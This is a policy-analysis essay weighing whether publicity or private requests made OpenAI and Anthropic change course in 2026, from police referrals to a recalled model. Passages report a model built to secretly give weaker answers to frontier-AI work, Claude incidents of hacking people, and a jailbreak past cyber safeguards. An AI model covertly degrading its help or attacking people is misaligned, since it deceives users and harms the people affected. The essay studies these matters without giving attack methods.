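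Ministers' demands explain some of the promises better than the deaths or the news coverage do. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would set up the contact point for police "per the request of the Ministers", and that their meeting had shown that Canadians expected more action. Ministers could also seek a new law, which OpenAI would have to obey even after the bad press faded. Justice Minister Sean Fraser had already warned that the government would make changes itself if OpenAI didn't make them very quickly, The Logic reported.

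Those demands depended on publicity. The Wire Report's *Solomon summons OpenAI officials over Tumbler Ridge report* (2026) linked the summons to the press coverage. As in OpenAI's restructuring, news reports alerted officials who had power over the company. But OpenAI was going to announce its restructuring plan anyway, whereas it had no known plans to announce that it had banned the shooter. The police did know about the ban, so ministers might eventually have found out from them.

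Publicity therefore very probably explains why OpenAI made these promises in February. Without the publicity, the contact point might never have existed, but better detection of returning users would probably have come anyway. Solomon told reporters that the case hadn't changed the government's approach to regulating AI but that "the urgency has changed", according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. This also suggests the main effect was on timing.

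The lawsuits that families filed on April 29 came two months too late to have caused the February promises, although the expectation of being sued could have contributed. That expectation may better explain OpenAI's April 28 website post, *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which set out the looser test for the general public and, as Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* pointed out, didn't mention Tumbler Ridge. But O'Leary had already described the same test in February, so the post isn't evidence that the suits changed the rule.

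Ministers and campaigners wanted more than OpenAI gave them. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the February promises "cold comfort" and asked for a national reporting threshold, because he didn't trust companies to set their own. In March, The Tyee (2026) published a similar argument, that OpenAI would go on making the same decisions alone and only act on them more aggressively. OpenAI later disclosed that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. But Rijo (2026) noted in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison. Without one, outsiders can't tell how much difference the new rules made.

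### What the insiders could know

The public first learned of the June debate from unnamed sources in the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI then confirmed much of their account. The day after the story appeared, the company said in an email that it had considered alerting Canadian authorities, according to Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*. OpenAI had little reason to admit this if it wasn't true, so we can be confident that the discussion took place.

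It is much less clear who at OpenAI wanted to alert the police. Fortune (2026) wrote that the dozen employees debated the question and "ultimately decided not to" do so. The Next Web (2026) wrote that some of them recommended contacting the police and that the company's leadership refused. The people who sued in September allege that the investigations team found a credible threat to real people and recommended a referral, and that the company's public relations side overruled the team.

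The differences matter for judging private pressure. If reviewers were split, managers had to side with somebody, so their refusal is weak evidence of whether they listen to staff. If the whole team recommended a referral and managers overruled it, this was a serious failure of private pressure. A dozen people took part in the discussion, but they may not all have wanted to call the police.

Someone who took part in the discussion could know what the flagged chats contained, who argued for a referral and what reason managers gave for refusing. But unless managers confided in them, they could only guess whether that was the real reason. They couldn't know what the police would have done, and in June nobody at OpenAI could know that the user would kill people. Employees who spoke after the attack may have remembered their doubts as stronger than they were.

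*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that one of the September complaints alleges that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, or someone in his chain of command made the decision, and that Altman ratified it. The complaint makes this claim "on information and belief", which means the plaintiffs believe it but don't know it first-hand. Their lead lawyer, Jay Edelson, said Lehane was concerned about the political and public relations fallout if the matter became public.

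If Edelson is right, fear of publicity made OpenAI less willing to make the referral to the RCMP that some employees wanted. A referral would have revealed a frightening conversation with ChatGPT to outsiders, while banning the account kept the conversation inside the company.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision or that the investigators reported to Lehane. Kwon said the investigators and the legal department reported to him, and he denied that political or public relations concerns had played any part. Emails or an organisation chart could disprove much of this in court, so it deserves more weight than a general denial. But Kwon has an interest in defending his own teams, and his quoted statement doesn't identify who made the decision.

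Other insiders can describe the company but may not know how it made the decision. A person with direct knowledge of OpenAI's safety operations told Mother Jones that its safety leaders take preventing harm very seriously. Another source, in a senior industry role, said that AI companies tend to marginalise safety in the race for growth. Both could be right, but neither claimed to have taken part in the June discussion. Tim Marple, who has criticised AI companies' self-regulation under his own name, worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, the year before that discussion.

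These accounts also reached the public because a refusal to alert police preceded a massacre. OpenAI's 200 referrals in one quarter may include many cases where managers agreed with worried reviewers, but such cases would rarely make the news.

Some of the missing evidence may yet come out. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Mother Jones published what it said were the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, without disclosing its sources. Authentic chats from June 2025 would help outsiders judge whether the case met OpenAI's old threshold. Unlike the chats, OpenAI's internal records could show why managers decided as they did. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has ordered the company to produce documents related to the shooting, and The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details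 of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reported on October 30 that OpenAI was contesting the order. Dated copies of each version of the referral rules would show whether the looser test came before the attack.

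## Anthropic's reversals on Claude Fable 5 and its draft bill, 2026

Two reversals by Anthropic in 2026 are much easier to date than OpenAI's change to its rules for alerting police. In June, Anthropic backed down a day after launching a model with restrictions that users couldn't see. In October, it promised within three days to change a draft bill that had leaked to the press. In both cases, most critics seem to have learned of the problem when everyone else did, so they had little chance to raise it privately first.

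### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the first publicly available model in Mythos, its most capable class. It also published a system card describing the model's abilities, risks and safeguards. According to the card, Fable 5 would identify "requests targeting frontier LLM development" (work on the most advanced language models) and "limit effectiveness" without notifying the user. A researcher using Fable 5 to build an AI system could therefore get a weaker model's answers without knowing it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

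AI researchers found the passage in the 319-page card and complained online. Some objected to the restriction itself as well as to its being hidden. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that the lab with the best model should stop using it for its own frontier work and let everyone else have access. On Wednesday, Anthropic said it would make the limits visible. A spokesperson said "We made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

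Anthropic disclosed the limits itself, in a passage of the system card. Without it, users might never have noticed the limits, which were designed to be invisible. Critics then drew attention to the passage. Tyler Johnston's worry about pressure campaigns applies here, because a lab that had left the passage out would probably have avoided the outcry.

The company's developer account gave a fuller explanation, which the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making one robust enough takes time. It could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release the model sooner, with few false alarms. The company now promised to send flagged requests visibly to an older model, Opus 4.8, as it already did with requests about cyberattacks and biology. Developers whose software calls the model directly would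 get a reason for each refusal.

Anthropic kept the restriction. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that the company would continue to downgrade some requests, partly because its terms of service forbid using its models to create competing systems and partly to stop foreign adversaries from catching up with the United States. Willison welcomed the new visibility but thought dropping the whole category of refusals would be much better. The visible limits probably also caught more harmless requests than hidden ones would have, if Anthropic was right that it could target hidden limits more narrowly.

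No private objection has come to light, and Anthropic hasn't said whether there was one. But its explanation implies that its staff compared visible and hidden limits before the launch, so somebody may have argued for visible ones and lost. Outside testers with early access might also have complained.

### What a fast reversal can prove

Anthropic reversed itself so quickly that coincidence is very unlikely. If it had been going to make the limits visible anyway within six months of launch, with every day equally likely, the chance of its doing so in the first two days would be about 1%. If it had been going to do so within a month, the chance would be about 7%. Something made it act that week, and the outcry is the obvious candidate.

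This is evidence about timing, and it doesn't rule out that Anthropic would have made the same change in August. The company's explanation even suggests that it may have planned to launch with hidden limits and replace them once it had built robust visible ones.

But Anthropic didn't claim to have such a plan, and this silence is more informative than the usual claim to have been working on a fix. Suppose 95% of companies with a plan would mention it, and 90% of companies without one would claim to have one anyway. Silence is then twice as likely from a company without a plan (10% against 5%). Starting from even odds, the probability that Anthropic had no plan rises to about 67%. The apology should raise it further, because a company that had intended the hidden limits as a stopgap would have little reason to call them the wrong tradeoff. So publicity was probably enough to cause the change.

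It is less clear how strong the publicity had to be. The concession was easy to make, because Anthropic already had a visible fallback for other kinds of requests and didn't have to give up the restriction. A company may reverse itself quickly because the pressure is intense, or because hardly anyone inside wants to defend the decision. In the second case, an email from a respected customer might have worked just as well. But Anthropic had apparently considered visible limits and rejected them, so an email that only repeated the familiar arguments might have failed.

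Nobody is known to have sent Anthropic a private request about Fable 5, so the case can't show that the company ignores such requests. OpenAI's exit agreements were different because departing employees had objected privately and the company had refused to change its standard terms. A critic can fairly count Fable 5 as a case where publicity worked, but shouldn't also count it as one where private pressure failed.

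### The leaked draft bill

In June 2026, Anthropic published proposals for regulating advanced AI. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that the government should be able to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm, with safeguards against abuse of that power. The company then drafted a federal bill based on these proposals and shared it confidentially in Congress. Politico published the draft on October 16.

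Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The draft would also override some state AI laws.

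Safety advocates compared it unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in July. In Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the main complaints were these:

- The outside evaluators who check a lab's models could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.
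- The court would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that nothing told it to consider the harm of leaving the model available.
- State legislatures and courts could no longer suspend a model because of catastrophic risks, so Calvin thought a dangerous model would probably be harder to block than under existing law.
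- The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

Hashim also found improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including its provisions on labs' security and on models that escape containment.

Anthropic first defended the draft. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". By Monday, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, had conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. The spokesperson's answer is evidence that Anthropic had no plan on Friday to narrow the clause, because a company preparing a better version would normally have mentioned it. The backlash therefore probably prompted the promise.

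Discussion drafts usually change as people comment on them, though, and Anthropic might have narrowed the clause later at a congressional office's request. As with Fable 5, there is stronger evidence that publicity determined the timing of the change than that the change required publicity.

### Who had seen the draft, and what they wanted

In a statement reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), Cimino said that Anthropic shared the draft with "a small number of congressional offices" working on the subject. Policymakers had wanted to know what the June proposals would look like as a bill. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later gave the same account. Neither named the offices or described their comments on the text.

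Cimino wrote that certain members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI law that didn't also constrain regulation by the states or the federal government. If their offices were among those asking for a draft, private pressure may have helped put the preemption clause in the bill. Advocates then used public pressure to narrow it. Private pressure can change what a lab does without making the public safer, so a count of successful private requests would need to record what people had asked for.

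Labs also put private pressure on lawmakers. The financial news service Newsquawk relayed a Punchbowl report that disagreements with Anthropic had stalled a bill on advanced AI that Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing. Lawmakers who hold up a bill over one company's objections are poorly placed to make private demands of that company.

Politico's sources were three anonymous people who knew about Anthropic's effort. One of them may have gone to a reporter after complaining to Anthropic without effect, in which case publicity worked after private pressure had failed. But a source could equally have gone straight to Politico, or leaked the draft for reasons unrelated to its safety provisions. Calvin and most of the other critics don't seem to have seen the text before Politico published it.

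### A promise to revise and a revision

Cimino made a firm promise only about preemption. He said Anthropic would update the text to make clear that states kept an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model. He wrote that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds" for how large a risk must be to block a model. He defended Anthropic's approach to the court's role and welcomed more discussion.

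Seven weeks later, there was still no sign of a revised bill. Around December 7, Amodei answered critics in a long post on X. A full Chinese translation appears in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. He admitted that the preemption clause had been too broad and that Anthropic shouldn't have made the text look like a complete bill. But he wasn't sure the company would draft any more legislative language, and thought it might be better to offer a looser framework that members of Congress could use to write their own bills. Anthropic could have circulated a new version privately, as it had the first, but his uncertainty makes that unlikely.

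Amodei also wrote that he hadn't read the draft, and that if it had been a serious attempt to pass a law, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks discussing it in Washington. His admission is more believable because it is embarrassing for a chief executive not to have read a text his company gave to Congress. But it also distances him from the text, and it is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's statement in October that Congress should act on these policies.

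The promised text didn't appear, but Anthropic's stated position went further than Cimino had said it would. Amodei now said federal rules should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed. He also wanted mandatory testing and audits, outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and a waiting period to slow the use of AI to build better AI.

The backlash is only one possible cause of this shift. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported on November 30 that Democrats would take control of both houses of Congress in January and that their leaders wanted a bill. Anthropic could therefore ask for stricter rules with a better chance of getting them. Amodei says his policy team had also been working on some of the new ideas while the first draft was circulating. Cimino gave this planned-anyway explanation some support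 in October, when he wrote that Anthropic was still working out whether it could turn those ideas into policy language. Neither man suggested at that point that Anthropic planned to abandon broad preemption, so the backlash explains that part of the shift better than it explains the waiting period.

Anthropic's promise about Fable 5 was much easier to check than its promise about the bill. Anthropic said the Fable 5 change would start that week, and any user who triggered the limits could see whether a fallback notice appeared. The promise about the bill had no deadline, and the public had seen the original text only because somebody leaked it. Counting both as wins in October would have equated a product change due within days with a text that might never exist. In December, Amodei said that Anthropic would support or try to amend state and federal bills according to how well they matched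 its principles. Its record on those bills will be a better test, and at least part of it will be public.

Publicity didn't change Anthropic's position on the courts, and the provision that most worried Calvin survived the backlash. According to 凤凰网, Amodei argued in the December post that agencies with unlimited power to block models may become lax because nobody makes them follow a rigorous process, whereas agencies that must justify themselves to a court are often stricter. Mowshowitz thinks the government must be able to block a model first and argue afterwards, as it had in effect done with Fable 5 in June.

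### The letter to Congress

Calvin also criticised a letter Anthropic had written to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked people at random. According to Calvin's list in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the letter called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". In other words, Anthropic blamed the way Claude had been set up and didn't think the incidents showed the model pursuing aims its developers didn't want. Anthropic later walked the statement back.

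Amodei agreed in October that the company could have handled the letter better. That makes it reasonably certain that the letter existed and had something wrong with it, but neither he nor Calvin said what prompted the retreat. Outside critics may have attacked the letter, a congressional office may have challenged it privately, or Anthropic's own researchers may have reexamined the incidents and decided that the explanation was wrong.

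The last possibility doesn't arise in the same way for an exit agreement or a draft bill, which set out what a company wants. The letter contained a claim about why a model had behaved as it did, and new evidence can prompt a correction to such a claim without anyone applying pressure. The case shouldn't count as evidence that publicity or private pressure worked until the dates of the letter, the criticism and the correction are known.

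### Calvin's list and Amodei's reply

The letter and the draft bill were two of nine items that Calvin listed in October to show that Anthropic's conduct didn't match its warnings about AI. Others included deals for $500 billion in computing power and a new version of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, which dropped commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if the company couldn't show that the risks were under control.

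In a long reply, Amodei called some of the items ordinary business, defended the policy changes as necessary flexibility, and accepted that the letter, the draft bill and a comment that "you can't do safety from second place" could have been handled better. He then listed choices from the same year that had helped safety and been "very costly to us commercially". If the list is accurate, it is good evidence against the view that Anthropic does only what is profitable. Mowshowitz agreed that the choices had come at substantial cost and saw no "nefarious schemes" behind them, though he thought that other legitimate considerations had forced the company to make several of them.

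A change's cost is much weaker evidence that public pressure didn't cause it, because a company that gives in to publicity will often accept a commercial loss to avoid a bigger one. A company might adopt an expensive safeguard out of conviction or fear of a scandal, so we can't infer its motive from the expense.

As in OpenAI's restructuring, criticism was so constant that timing does little to show whether it caused a change. Amodei wrote that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size weren't harshly criticised "basically every day". The table gives an assessment of six of his examples.

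| Choice on Amodei's list | Reason to doubt that public pressure caused it | Reason it can't be excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting SB 53, California's AI safety law | Amodei says that regulation was unpopular and that supporting it was politically dangerous | Safety advocates had campaigned publicly for an earlier California bill |
| Strong safeguards against biological misuse | Amodei cites the company's own trials and attempts at misuse that it blocked | An attack planned with Claude would be a scandal |
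| Holding back Mythos | Anthropic revealed the model only in April, which left little time for a campaign | A wave of hacking after a release would also be a scandal |
| Publishing the June proposals | No campaign is known to have demanded these particular proposals | Congress was already negotiating over AI laws |
| Refusing the Pentagon's terms on surveillance and autonomous weapons | The government was pressing for the opposite | The dispute became public, so giving way would have been embarrassing |
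| Giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund | The gift was expensive | Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and needed a good reputation |

The safeguards against biological misuse and the delay to Mythos are the decisions most likely to have been made without public pressure. Anthropic had technical reasons for both, and neither is known to have followed public criticism of its conduct. Internal test results dated before the decisions would strengthen this explanation, but they couldn't rule out fear of future publicity, since any executive worried about a disaster would also expect it to be reported.

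Amodei said in his December post that nobody had pressured Anthropic to publish the June proposals. This is plausible if he meant that no campaign had targeted the company. But The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* called the timing deliberate. Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court and preparing to sell shares, while Congress discussed a deal that would override state AI laws in exchange for online safety rules. These were reasons to publish a proposal even if nobody had demanded one.

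Better evidence comes from things the company did without seeking credit. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, May 2025) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Anthropic had been lobbying members of Congress against a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI, and that this had irritated the White House. A company that only wanted to look responsible would have less reason to risk that irritation by lobbying in private. The report also supports Amodei's later statement that most of Anthropic's policy work happened out of public view, although the sources could have been people who wanted the company to get the credit. The draft bill's broad preemption clause shows that private lobbying can also seek less strict rules than a company's public reputation suggests.

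A costly choice made entirely without publicity would count against the idea that labs improve only when exposed. It still wouldn't show that private requests work, because Amodei doesn't say in his list that anyone had asked for these choices.

The December post describes two private attempts to influence companies, both of which failed. They concerned SB 1047, an earlier California bill on AI safety that the governor vetoed in 2024. In the account that 凤凰网 translated, Amodei spent weeks on the bill, talked to other companies about their objections and wrote much of a letter proposing amendments. Anthropic then tried to persuade the industry to soften its opposition. Amodei thinks it nearly succeeded, but the other companies decided that even the amended bill was too strict. An investor also threatened Anthropic to try to make it oppose the bill outright, but Anthropic published a letter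 of cautious support instead.

Amodei has reasons to present Anthropic as reasonable and hard to intimidate, and the other companies might describe the talks differently. But his is a rare account of private pressure on AI labs from someone who both applied and resisted it. He gave it more than two years later because he was answering public criticism about a different bill.

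## Private interventions that later came to light

The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after its launch and two days after the company promised to make the model's hidden limits visible. This time the pressure came by phone, after Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials that his researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. In 2025, government testers in the United States and Britain had also privately reported security flaws to OpenAI and Anthropic, which fixed many of them before the public knew about them.

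### The call from Amazon's chief executive

In Fable 5's first week, Amazon researchers testing the model found a jailbreak, a way to make a model do something its safeguards should prevent. The jailbreak gave them information that Anthropic had meant to withhold because it could help a cyberattacker. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Jassy mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. He added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every lab's best models, not just Anthropic's.

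That account comes from two people familiar with Amazon. A third told Cai and Haslett (*Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, 2026) that Amazon was responding to a government request for feedback. Both versions suit Amazon, because in both Jassy was not trying to have the model withdrawn.

On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Amodei joined three calls and argued that the bypass was narrow, but the officials disagreed. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports, citing a source at Anthropic, that the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get government approval before any foreign national could use either model, with criminal and civil penalties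 if it disobeyed. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

The government lifted the controls on June 30. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models, warn them about serious jailbreaks, and put staff and computing power into joint research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* described similar commitments as conditions for bringing the model back online.

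Officials and Anthropic disagree about what the government first asked for. David Sacks, who advises the White House, wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that he refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). The source at Anthropic described only a demand to take the models down, with no details of the threat. Refusing to repair a fault would reflect much worse on Anthropic than refusing to withdraw its main product within 90 minutes. But the company didn't announce a repair for another 18 days, so a demand to fix the model or withdraw it that afternoon was in practice a demand to withdraw it.

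### Persuasion, law and publicity

Anthropic resisted hours of private persuasion, then complied with a legal order in under five hours. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", but the company would have risked penalties by defying it. Publicity can't explain the withdrawal, because the government had already issued the order when Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) broke the news that Friday.

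The withdrawal therefore counts against the strong claim that only publicity moves labs, but the pressure came from officials with legal power, as it did in OpenAI's restructuring.

Amazon had good reasons to avoid a scandal. It was a cloud supplier to Anthropic (The Next Web, *Amazon’s CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown*, 2026) and had invested at least $13 billion in the company. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Roytburg (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* that buyers would now have to consider the government's power to shut the company down. Even an investor with this much to lose may draw in the government, perhaps unintentionally.

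Amazon's report to Anthropic had no known effect before officials stepped in. Anthropic had at most two days to act on it, too little time for its inaction to count as a refusal. Still, Anthropic thought the finding was minor, so it probably wouldn't have withdrawn Fable 5 at Amazon's request.

Jassy's call may not have been necessary for the order either, because the government already had other reasons to act:

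- Anthropic had shown officials a list of 111 organisations that would get access to Mythos, then disclosed that about 50 more already had it. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos*.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, the Post also reported.
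- At least five other companies called officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning.
- On June 11, Senator Mark Warner quoted the NSA's director as saying that Mythos had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours during an authorised exercise, TechSpot reported.

Gizmodo noted that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Post, whose story made Amazon's warning look less important. But the NSA's campaign for controls also makes it harder to explain why the order came that Friday. The agency hadn't secured them before the launch, and a source close to Anthropic says the government raised no objection when the company gave notice of the launch. The order came about a day after Jassy's call, so the call probably determined the timing, although the government might have imposed controls within weeks without it.

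Amodei's response may have mattered too. A senior official blamed the controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the warning (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Someone familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Officials have an interest in blaming the company, but if they are right, the call was not enough by itself to bring about the order, and Anthropic could have avoided it by agreeing to a private request.

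Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on June 25 that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to customers the government had approved. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI announced the next day that it would do so. OpenAI said this was not how it preferred to release models. The administration had lifted the limits by July 8, after government testing, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

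The private request succeeded without an order, but OpenAI had just seen the same government shut down a competitor's best models. The threat remains. In October, the Pentagon official Emil Michael said that export controls could keep AI labs in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). A lab that agrees to an official's polite request may be thinking of what happened in June 2026, even if nobody mentions it.

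### Flaws that government testers reported

In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested products from OpenAI and Anthropic. On September 12, each company published an account of flaws these bodies had found.

According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI worked with the company in July on the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. CAISI found two flaws and reported them immediately, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. AISI had begun separate tests in May and sent more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI described several kinds of fixes that followed but did not say how long they took.

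Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) described about a year of similar work. The company had patched some flaws, restructured its safeguards in response to another, and was still using a recent finding to improve them. It didn't say how long any of the repairs took.

The one-day repair is the best evidence so far that a private report can be enough to make a lab act. OpenAI called the flaws novel, and it is unlikely to have done so if its engineers had already scheduled a fix. OpenAI reported the repair time itself, but CAISI knew when it had sent the report and could have contradicted a false figure. Instead, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) directed readers to the companies' posts and credited CAISI's work with "concrete security improvements". CAISI also benefits from that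 conclusion, so this is not independent confirmation.

Nobody is known to have threatened OpenAI with publicity or legal action. The companies had agreed to the tests voluntarily, and the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* acknowledged that the work depended on access the companies provided. A tester who publicised an unrepaired flaw could have lost that access and helped attackers. The companies may still have wanted to stay on good terms with governments that could regulate them. They also had reason to fear that someone would exploit the flaws and cause a public scandal. That fear is hard to separate from an ordinary wish to protect customers.

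The repair was clearly in OpenAI's own interest. It had invited the testers in to find weaknesses in its products, so CAISI mostly gave it information it lacked rather than a reason to act. Getting a company to fix a flaw it wants to find takes much less pressure than persuading it to give up something it values.

### Technical faults and costly policies

People inside a company usually don't defend a technical fault, and engineers can often repair it without asking the board. OpenAI's exit agreements, by contrast, protected the company from criticism, and its restructuring plan was worth billions of dollars to investors, so somebody at the company had to give something up before either could change.

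Critics and companies can also agree more easily that a technical fault exists. A tester can demonstrate an attack, and the company can repeat it after the repair to see whether it still works. No such test can settle whether a contract is unfair or a launch too early. Both sides have a reason to keep quiet about a security flaw until the company has fixed it, so security researchers often agree to delay publication. Critics of a policy have no similar reason to wait.

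The table compares private requests by what they would have cost the company.

| Private request | Cost of agreeing | Threat behind it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI reports two flaws to OpenAI, July 2025 | Apparently low | None known | Repair within one business day |
| CAISI and AISI report flaws to Anthropic, 2024 to 2025 | Mostly low, but one finding led to a redesign | None known | Some patches, one redesign, some work unfinished |
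| Officials ask Anthropic to cut off a telecommunications company, 2026 | One customer's access | Possible government action | Anthropic agrees quickly |
| Officials ask Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, June 2026 | Its main new product | Export controls | Anthropic refuses, then obeys an order |
| Officials ask OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, June 2026 | A delay of about two weeks for most customers | The recent order against Anthropic | OpenAI agrees |

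Cost and legal threats explain these results reasonably well, although five cases can't establish a pattern. Anthropic's redesign shows that a lab will sometimes do more than the minimum without a known threat. But the company wanted better safeguards anyway, and they didn't require it to take a product off the market.

The dispute over Fable 5 began with a technical finding and became a policy argument because the two sides disagreed about whether there was a serious fault. Anthropic said that weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities, and that it deliberately blocked some harmless requests to leave a margin for error. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. If she is right, the new filter made Fable 5 less useful to defenders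 for little gain in safety. The government got what it asked for, but that doesn't show that the request was good.

### How outsiders found out

Anthropic couldn't hide the withdrawal of a model it had supplied to hundreds of millions of people. It announced the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, which didn't mention Amazon. Reporters then looked for the cause. By June 14, the Wall Street Journal, Politico and Axios had described Amazon's role, and Reuters had confirmed Jassy's involvement through an unnamed source, in a story Arab News ran as *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026).

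Nearly all the sources were anonymous, and each side had something to gain. Officials could justify the order by citing a warning from a trusted company. People close to Amazon could present Jassy's remarks as incidental or as an answer to a request. People close to Anthropic could emphasise how little warning it had received. The sources all agreed that Amazon's finding had reached the government before the order, so that point is well supported, but Jassy's motive and the exact wording of the officials' demands are much less certain.

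Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the call. Its spokesperson said it was "not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks" and that the company didn't share details. Other warnings about other models may therefore have gone unreported because no product disappeared afterwards.

A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had asked Anthropic several weeks earlier to end the telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and that Anthropic had quickly done so. Reporters were investigating Anthropic's relationship with the government only because it had since broken down. The request became public as background to an unsuccessful one, and it would probably have stayed private if Anthropic and the government had remained on good terms.

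Much of the bargaining over Fable 5 stayed private even after the dispute became international news. Fortune (2026) couldn't establish what Anthropic had done to get Mythos 5 partly restored on June 26. On the day the controls ended, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was still unclear what the company had changed. Most of what outsiders now know about the fix comes from Anthropic itself.

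The testers' reports, by contrast, became public because the companies chose to announce them. Publishing such an account makes a lab look careful and cooperative, and a testing body look worth its budget. The timing may also have helped. MLex's *OpenAI and Anthropic vulnerabilities found by US, UK safety institutes* (2025) noted that a California bill requiring AI developers to disclose their safety testing practices was clearing the legislature, so the companies had a reason to advertise what they already did voluntarily. CyberScoop also covered the announcements, but a news story based on a company's post adds little independent evidence about how quickly the company fixed a vulnerability.

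Companies that choose which repairs to describe will tend to choose flattering ones. OpenAI gave a repair time for the two flaws CAISI reported but none for the problems AISI reported, which it may have fixed just as quickly, though some may have taken months. A flaw that a lab had decided not to fix would be unlikely to appear in such a post. Anthropic's admission that some work was unfinished makes its account slightly more credible, but the company presented its list as examples, not as a complete record.

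### Why there is still no success rate

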